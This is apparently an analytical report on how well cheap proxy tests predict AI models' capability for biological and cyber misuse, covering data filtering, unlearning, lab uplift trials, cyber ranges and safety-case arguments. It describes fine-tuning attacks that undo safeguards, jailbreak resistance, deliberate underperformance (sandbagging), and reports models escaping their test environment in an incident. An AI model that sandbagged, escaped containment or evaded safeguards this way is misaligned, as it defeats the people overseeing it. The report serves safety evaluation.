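Misuse involves much more than answering questions about a hazardous subject. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more of what it involves by evaluating the same 12 commercial models in three ways. They gave the models a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, measured how well each model resisted repeated attempts to get around its safeguards, and rated how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations between these three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56.

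A knowledge score therefore seems to be a weak guide to the other two. But the sample is only 12 models, and even the largest of these correlations has a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.86. Resistance also depends on how a developer trains a model to refuse and filters its answers, so it doesn't measure skill.

The ratings of harmful answers are the most relevant part because they come closer to measuring what the model could contribute to misuse. Knowledge scores rose within every family of models over 41 months of releases, while these ratings stayed within 8.6 points of each other. The newer models' extra knowledge may not have made their answers more usable. The ratings could also be too coarse to show a difference, since the language model that produced them scored answers 18 points higher than human experts did. Jin and colleagues use the ratings only to rank models.

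### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

All these studies compare models as their developers built them, so any two models differ in many ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch that differed only in how much text about hazardous biology their training data contained.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To build a filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. In the strongest version, they deleted every training document containing two or more of these terms. This removed between 8 and 9 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and slightly more in the final stage. A milder version sent suspicious documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones.

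The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers used two stricter versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the researchers never showed the model the options side by side, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

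| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options separate | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing gives about 25 percent on both biology tests, so filtering removed about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The general score fell by only half a point. An evaluator who judged the two models by their general scores would have thought they knew almost the same amount about hazardous biology, when they were about 10 points apart.

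A test in ordinary biology might have given a better indication. O'Brien and colleagues measured school and college biology separately, and their claim that filtering did no apparent harm is about abilities outside biology. It would be useful to know how much filtering affects performance in neighbouring subjects, because evaluators would choose related tasks from those subjects.

The experiment has other limits. The models were small, handled only text and had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original test, so they didn't show that filtering works as well on a much stronger model. The multiple-choice questions test facts, whereas misuse may depend more on planning or practical skill. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training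 data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

### Whether the removal lasts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which trains a model to process harmful text differently so that it can no longer use its knowledge of the subject. In ordinary testing, the two approaches lowered the hazardous-biology scores about equally.

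The filtered and circuit-broken models differed when the researchers trained them further. Additional training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also largely resisted deliberate attempts to teach them hazardous biology, through up to 10,000 rounds of training on about 300 million tokens. Attackers can usually undo earlier methods within a few hundred rounds.

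O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that further training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. If so, a low score after unlearning shows what the model does now, but not what it could do after an attacker has worked on it. Evaluators with access to the model's weights can check by training it a little further and testing it again. A jump in the score means the knowledge was still there, but even without a jump, a more determined attacker might succeed.

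Even the filtered models could use hazardous information they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text in this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the text.

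A test without documents may therefore greatly understate what a filtered model can do with a search engine. It is less clear how much this matters for uplift, because a person with the search engine could find and read the same documents. The model would help most when the person couldn't understand the documents.

The researchers also tried to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further by training them on false information about hazardous biology, but this often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess the expected answers, in which case the scores rose without any gain in knowledge.

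### How a change to one ability misleads the evaluator

The correlation between models' scores on two tasks depends partly on how developers usually train models. For example, if most developers collect text from the same parts of the internet, models that know a lot of ordinary biology will usually know a lot of hazardous biology too. The correlation may not hold for a model that was trained differently.

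Filtering can lead an evaluator to overestimate the danger, as when the general score stayed high even though the hazardous knowledge was mostly gone. Unlearning can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer suppresses a model's answers to the kind of question that evaluators use as a related task. The score falls, and the evaluator concludes that the model probably can't help with misuse, although an attacker could restore the suppressed answers.

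Specialised training can also cause an underestimate. Training a model intensively to find flaws in software, so that companies can repair them, might barely change how well it writes ordinary programs. An evaluator who used ordinary programming as the related task would then miss most of the gain. The formula that Ruan and colleagues used can allow for some specialisation, because their data included models built for programming and one of their three components reflected programming ability. It can't allow for a kind of specialisation that no earlier model had.

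A model may also underperform selectively on some tests, which breaks the link between what it scores and what it can do.

To judge whether a correlation still applies, an evaluator needs to know what the developer filtered out, suppressed or emphasised. Outsiders often can't find this out. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering worked.

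### Calibrating on harmless pairs

A sceptic could object that these correlations are irrelevant. They come from public benchmarks, and hardly anyone has measured performance on the misuse tasks themselves. Even the hazardous-knowledge tests are proxies that their designers deliberately made harmless.

The usual reply is that evaluators can calibrate their predictions on pairs of harmless tasks that differ about as much as the related task and the misuse task do, just as researchers could use such pairs to test experts. If the related task is a written test and the misuse task is long practical work, evaluators would collect many harmless subjects that have both kinds of task. They would then record how often, and by how much, predictions from the written test underestimated performance on the practical work.

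This is a reasonable way to get a first estimate, and much better than assuming that the error is zero. It works only if the evaluator sets the test up as strictly as the real problem:

- The program that makes the predictions must not see any model's score on the target task, because it would have none for the misuse task.
- It must also not see close relatives of the target, such as another version of the same benchmark.
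- The models in the test should include some from developers, or with kinds of training, that the program has not seen before.

In most of the studies above, the researchers could learn from models that had already attempted the target task. This made prediction easier, so their errors are probably smaller than those an evaluator should expect for a misuse task.

The evaluator also needs many pairs to estimate how large the errors can get. With 59 independent pairs, there is a 95 percent chance that the largest error observed is at least as large as the true 95th percentile of errors, compared with only about 64 percent for 20 pairs. Pairs that share tasks or models are not fully independent, so the evaluator would need more of them.

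The misuse pair may be unlike all the harmless pairs, in which case adding more of them doesn't help. The evaluator has to judge which harmless pairs are about as far apart as the misuse pair before seeing any misuse results, and shared subject matter wasn't a good guide. Developers also treat hazardous abilities differently from harmless ones. They publish scores on ordinary benchmarks and try to improve them, while some remove hazardous material. Two harmless tasks can therefore stay closely correlated across models while the correlation between the related task and the misuse task breaks down.

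Researchers could reduce the second problem by including pairs in which they have deliberately changed one of the two abilities. For example, they could filter a harmless subject out of a model's training data and see how badly its scores on neighbouring subjects predict its score on the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so others could start by running the neighbouring biology tests on them, without training a model from scratch.

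## What laboratory trials and cyber tests show

In biology and computer security, researchers have tested AI models on related tasks that are easy to run and also on tasks much closer to misuse. Comparing the results gives some idea of how large the error is when people judge a model's capability for misuse from the related tasks. Clean comparisons are rare, though, because the two kinds of test often involve different models.

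### Written tests in virology

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 specialists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review.

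Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so the test is a related task in the strict sense.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the specialists on the questions those specialists had answered. SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. No specialist who took the test matched either of these newer models.

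OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest score, 55.8 percent, from September. SecureBio got 57.8 percent for a pre-release version of Astra but left out the questions that the model refused. Some other published figures are not comparable at all. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a 279-question version and drops the 172 questions that need images.

OpenAI gave Astra three other tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The specialist mark in the table is the score of a specialist at the 80th percentile, except on the test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), where it is the score of the specialists' most common answer to each question.

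| Test | Specialist mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

All four tests are meant to measure much the same kind of help, but Astra's raw score is above the specialist mark on two and below it on the other two. On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above the mark depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals.

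The specialists also did worse on unpublished procedures than on published ones, while Astra did better. This is only weak evidence because different specialists took the two tests, but it fits the earlier warning that different tasks may be difficult for people and for models.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

A model can score well on all of these tests without anyone doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether models help novices do that physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

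The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a laboratory virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence, which Hong and colleagues designed to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

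Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. None of the separate tasks showed a statistically significant difference either. The AI group seemed better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and succeeded about six days sooner. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

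#### Why the result is not proof of no effect

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

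The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial. But they chose this analysis only after completion rates proved low, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect is smaller than a limit they set beforehand. They suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Hong and colleagues set no such limit, but both of their intervals end well below five. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift for these novices with these models. It can't exclude a doubling, which could matter if many people tried.

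In a companion study to the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated how well novices would do, even without AI. The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

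### The same generation of models on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also studied novices, but had them work only on computers. The 57 participants used largely the same mid-2025 models to work on eight sets of biology problems, and worked for up to 13 hours on the longest set. The table compares some of their results with those of the laboratory trial.

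| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long design problem, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

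On the first test in this study, novices with AI outscored specialists, who averaged 22.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues say that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all tasks, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent.

This is the fairest comparison available between written biology tasks and laboratory work, because the models and dates nearly match. An evaluator who had used the virology test to predict uplift in the laboratory would have been badly wrong. However, the participants differed, and only ten people answered the written questions.

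In the test in the third row, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper describing the method they needed, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. They suspect this was because participants had to read rather than search for information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is shaky. But if they are right, the large gains on the other tests may come partly from finding information faster, and an attacker who already had the right paper would gain less.

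### What was missing at the bench

Some of the gap comes from how people use the models. On a written test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of what they were looking at. Heavier use alone doesn't seem to close the gap, since the people who used the models most were no better at growing cells.

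Written tests also leave out manual and visual skills. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as sterile technique better by watching than by reading.

The models also made mistakes. They gave reasonable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials when participants tried to assemble DNA. A specialist might have noticed these errors. Novices with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

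Which explanation is the main one matters because a new model can make fewer mistakes, but it can't give a novice manual skill. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median specialist on three computer-based tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, got a perfect score on designing DNA fragments, and two other models got perfect scores on programming a laboratory robot.

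The mistakes that held back participants in 2025 may therefore be much rarer now, and anyone with a robot could have it do some of the manual work. This inference mixes different models and dates and relies on another related task, but it is enough reason not to treat the 2025 trial as evidence about 2026 models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt at misuse. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one project. The trial may therefore understate how much current models help with each step and overstate how close a novice would come to completing the whole project.

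### Ordinary use in working laboratories

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the harmless use of models in real biology laboratories as an example of a related task. A study of such use would include the hands-on work that written tests leave out. But most people in a working laboratory are trained scientists, and Hong and colleagues think scientific training may explain why other researchers have reported larger benefits. An expert can ask a precise question, spot a wrong answer and fit good advice into an experiment that already works.

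Results from ordinary laboratories would therefore be better evidence about an attacker with scientific training than about a novice. A test of GPT-5.5 suggested a similar difference. Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. For one set of samples, it proposed experiments that closely matched a real unpublished study. On sensitive topics, it gave general direction but withheld practical detail. SecureBio concluded that such answers probably give novices limited help but could still help experienced people plan their work.

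Those were conversations, with no laboratory work to check them against. A study of ordinary use would be more informative if it compared scientists working with and without AI and recorded which steps the model sped up. A survey of satisfied users couldn't separate the model's help from what they would have managed without it.

### From puzzles to real systems

Tests of hacking ability come in roughly three kinds. In a short puzzle, the solver knows there is a flaw to find and that it is probably close by. In a simulated network, or "range", the attacker must complete many connected steps and recover when one fails. On real systems, the attacker has no guarantee that a flaw exists.

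Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to run the same two models through all three kinds of test. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last row shows the share of 226 challenges each model solved, and the other rows show average success rates, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Kind of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
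|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The first two kinds of short challenge greatly overstated what Sol could do on real systems. They also understated how much better Astra is, because Sol was already near the top of the scale. Astra scored 6 and 15 points higher than Sol on these challenges, but more than twice as high on real systems. OpenAI has since retired its own puzzle tests for the same reason.

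Evasion barely changed, while every other skill improved. Of the skills in the suite, evasion is the closest to staying unnoticed, so an attack that depends on it may have become little easier, even if the model is much better at finding flaws. An average over all the short challenges would hide this difference.

Irregular had also sorted the real systems by predicted difficulty. Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones, so predicted difficulty was almost no help in telling where it would succeed. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any in the top group, called "Elite", so the ranking has some value, but it is a poor guide below that level.

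#### Why puzzles give little warning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a cyber range where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. If two models were equally capable and each finished about half the time, their results over 10 attempts each would still differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

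Puzzle scores may not predict such a result, because small differences in the success rate per step compound over a long attempt. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 85 percent of steps would finish about once in 180 attempts. It would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and at 98.4 percent to finish 6 times in 10.

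A model could thus improve from poor to very good on puzzles as hard as one of these steps while its score on the range stayed near zero. The next two points of improvement on the puzzles would double its success on the range. To detect a two-point difference four times out of five, evaluators would need roughly 900 puzzle attempts with each model, and Irregular's short suite has 22 challenges. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed step, so success on the range probably rises less steeply than this.

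Memorization can also distort test results. Astra scored 100 percent on one test of known software flaws. OpenAI found that in one task the model had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and had instead used a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score, and it built a second version with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new version, so memorization does not explain all of its improvement.

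### Whether capability becomes harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even a perfect measurement of capability is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on how often criminals would use the capability and how much damage they would do. Criminals will adopt a model if it saves money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts the model and whether it allows attacks that were impossible before.

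Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away money or access. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count of phishing dropped sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. They infer that writing the messages was probably never what limited phishing.

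Cormac Herley argues that scammers make some messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes measures the wrong skill.

The phishing figures in this argument are now old and cover only one kind of crime. But a model's success at breaking into a system in a test doesn't show that a criminal would choose to use it or could profit from it, and comparing test scores can't settle either question.

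In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems that nobody had prepared as an exercise. This clearly shows that skills seen in tests can work against real networks. Irregular's results also support this, since Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date phone.

The incident provides much less evidence about how often such attacks would succeed. One success sets a lower bound on what the models can do, but nobody has a count of comparable attempts that failed. The models also had a developer's computing resources, which few criminals could match. Because no criminal was involved, the incident does little to answer Lukošiūtė and Swanda's question about adoption. Newer evidence goes against them on cost. Irregular estimates that successful attacks cost substantially less with Astra than with Sol, assuming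 the same price per token.

Irregular also found that Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The model exploited a flaw in a browser component, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary browsers have. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past that layer. A test on real software can therefore still omit the defence that would have stopped the attack.

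### Why the two fields differ

The tests on related tasks overstated practical capability in both fields, but for different reasons. In the hacking tests, the model does the whole task itself. Sol's main weaknesses were in sustaining a long attack and finding flaws that nobody had planted. A few months later, Astra was considerably better at both.

In the laboratory, a person has to do the work, and part of the gap came from what that person lacked. Better models may not close that part nearly as fast. Evaluators shouldn't assume from hacking ability's move from puzzles to real systems that biology will follow on the same schedule, nor should they assume that the gap in biology will stay as wide as it was in 2025.

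Cheap tests can also understate danger in either field, which is a worse mistake than overstating it. A model's refusals can lower its biology score, as Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test suggests. In cyber, once a model reaches the top score on a set of puzzles, those puzzles can't measure further progress.

Evaluators can correct their mistakes much faster in computer security than in laboratory trials. The owner of a system can let them attack it, and they can run the same test again when developers release a new model. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory and published their results six months later, after newer models had come out.

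## What a conservative bound on capability requires

Tests on related tasks can overstate or understate a model's capability for misuse, so a cautious evaluator has to make sure that any error overstates it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts distantly related tasks as evidence for a "conservative bound", but evaluators can be conservative in two very different ways.

An evaluator who sees a model fail a related task may conclude that it can't do the misuse task either. That conclusion sets an upper bound on the model's capability. If the conclusion is false, a developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

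An evaluator who sees a model pass the related task may treat it as capable of the misuse as a precaution, without having shown that it is. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted money on safeguards or withheld a useful product, but nobody has underestimated the danger.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, find both kinds of reasoning in AI developers' usual practice. If a model can do the proxy tasks, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model. If evaluators can't get the model to do them, the developer assumes that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. This assumption needs a great deal of supporting argument, while the precaution needs hardly any because the developer is already assuming that the model has the dangerous capability.

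A pass can also support a lower bound, the claim that the model has at least a certain level of capability. In their companion paper on the limits of evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can firmly establish lower bounds but cannot establish upper bounds. But the lower bound is firm only for the task the model did. To extend it to the misuse task, an evaluator has to show that the related task covers every skill the misuse needs.

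### Similarity has no direction

The similarity score that Vaccaro and colleagues propose can't show which of two similar tasks a particular model will fail. Translating a contract from Dutch into English, for example, is very similar to translating it from English into Dutch. But many people do one well and the other badly, and an employer can't tell from the similarity which one a particular translator will fail.

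An evaluator could calculate upper and lower bounds on a model's success rate at a misuse task if experts could guarantee that it never differs by more than 10 percentage points from the model's success rate at a related task. Experts who judge the two tasks to be similar don't guarantee this, and a bound calculated from a correlation holds only for most models in a group like the one used to measure the correlation.

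A related task gives an upper bound on a model's capability for misuse only if every model that can do the misuse task can also do the related task. A model that can't do the related task then can't do the misuse task either. An evaluator can argue that this condition holds by showing that every way of carrying out the misuse includes the related task, or that the related task is so much easier that any model capable of the misuse could do it too.

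Neither defence depends on the tasks being alike. Someone who can't walk up a flight of stairs won't climb Everest, even though the two tasks are not much alike.

Evaluators who work with success rates need a stronger version of the premise, which is that the model succeeds at the related task at least as often as it would at the misuse task. A model could have every skill the related task needs and still not meet this condition if the scoring is as strict as in the exercise with ten additions.

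### Five premises behind an upper bound

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Six industries in Britain use them, according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the idea to AI. The simplest safety case it describes is an inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

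For a related task and a misuse task, the inability argument has five premises:

1. The evaluators have found the routes that attackers could take.
2. On each route, the related task is necessary for the misuse task or easier than it.
3. The evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.
4. The model failed the related task, in enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation.
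5. Nothing that happens after the test, such as further training or better tools, will overturn the result.

If all five hold, attackers of the kind considered can't use the model for the misuse. The evaluator has no upper bound if any one of them fails, however good the evidence for the other four.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute wrote out an inability argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024). They start from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into narrower claims until evaluators can check each one against evidence. The table shows one branch of the argument.

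| Step | Claim | Suggested support |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Risk analysis and outside experts |
| Proxy tasks | Two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, are adequate tests of this | Experiments and expert opinion |
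| Result | The model did not score above the apprentices' mark in automated tests with human oversight | The scores and an independent review |
| Elicitation | The evaluators tried hard enough, and the model did not hide its ability | Records of the attempts, further training and outside audits |

The ordering premise belongs in the second row. Goemans and colleagues consider the puzzles adequate if a model's failure to beat the mark implies that the threat isn't a concern. But they define a proxy task as one where performance correlates with the real capability, and a correlation doesn't support that implication.

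They suggest that the puzzles might be adequate because they resemble necessary steps of the attack, or simply because they strongly predict success at essential tasks. Only the resemblance to necessary steps could lead to an ordering premise. Even then, the evaluator would have to show that attackers can't skip those steps and that the puzzles are no harder than the steps.

The apprentices' mark is another weak point because a model may score below it on average and still solve the few kinds of puzzle that matter most in a real attack. Clymer and colleagues give a biology example with the same problem, in which the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of weapons-related questions correctly. A model that answers 40 percent correctly fails this task, but it could still help an attacker if those answers include the ones the attacker lacks.

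Goemans and colleagues list objections, which they call defeaters, to their own argument. One is that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. They also assume some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. They offer the template as a proof of concept, and it is most useful for showing exactly where such an argument could fail.

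A more recent framework, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), still allows for the claim that a system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it. Its example of such an argument also cites training the model to refuse forbidden requests. This is poor support for the claim because such training leaves the skills in place.

### Routes that nobody foresaw

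Evaluators can't test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the "easiest" threats, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be very dangerous elsewhere. This is another ordering premise, about threats instead of tasks, and it has the same weakness, since the attacks that are easiest for people may not be the easiest for a model.

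For kinds of attack that nobody can describe in advance, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. They admit that harm could spread faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a single unexpected route is enough to refute the ordering premise. Suppose evaluators show that a model can't find new flaws in software. An attacker doesn't need that skill to use a published flaw. Astra did much the same in OpenAI's test when it fell back on a flaw it had memorized.

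The usual reply is that misuse by people is easier to map than harm by an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators need to find only the routes that malicious people could find, and past attacks are a reasonable guide to those. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think evaluators could perhaps justify the premise for misuse if they understand the threats as well as the attackers do, though that would be difficult where the attacker is a state. They see no way to justify it for autonomous systems, which might exploit routes that no human would notice.

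The reply is good when the attacker makes the plan and uses the model as an assistant. It is weaker when the attacker gives the model a goal and lets it choose the method, because the model may find a route that neither the attacker nor the evaluators considered. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment without anyone planning it. As models become able to work alone for longer, evaluators will find it harder to separate the two cases.

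### Matching an attacker's effort

Barnett and Thiergart's best example of poor elicitation comes from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who had taken the first result as an upper bound would have greatly underestimated the model's capability.

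The problem is not specific to this old model. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails several parts of a task might also learn what it lacks from information in its instructions. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests can't establish upper bounds on capability.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can limit what every possible method might bring out. But an evaluator assessing misuse only needs to show that attackers won't get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Barnett and Thiergart agree that only abilities that people can elicit matter for misuse, and they note that developers can give evaluators advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Attackers can catch up if they steal the model's weights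 (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or if the developer publishes them. Despite these possible advantages, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing evaluations were very likely to miss important threats or abilities.

Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of people doing the proxy tasks. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the tasks the way the examples show. But it might succeed in another way, or the evaluators might have used too few examples. Goemans and colleagues add that some attackers, especially states, may have better training material than the evaluators.

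A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered this hypothetical and thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international report with more than 100 contributors, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. An evaluator today needs more evidence that a model is not sandbagging than Goemans and colleagues thought necessary.

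Better elicitation can also provide more evidence than extra trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a testing method that would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the method fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a single success to learn as much from a fixed list of prompts that produce harm 0.1 percent of the time in a dangerous model and 0.05 percent in an acceptable one. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large benchmark can be weaker evidence than a few skilled attempts.

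### What 300 failures establish

Suppose a model fails a related task in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 percent. Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of consecutive failures that excludes a success rate of 1 percent with less than a 5 percent chance of error.

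A model that fails all 300 trials may still be able to do the task. A model with a success rate of 0.1 percent would fail all 300 about 74 percent of the time. If a rate of 0.1 percent is dangerous, the evaluator needs almost 3,000 trials without a success to rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a statistical test of whether a model's success rate is below a chosen threshold. Their method allows for some successes, so one success in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the success rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. They also describe a procedure in which evaluators check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, the procedure needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

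An evaluator who tests many capabilities has more chances to clear one wrongly. One correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a total error of 5 percent, each needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known claims that a capability was absent relied on too few trials for the thresholds in the accompanying policies.

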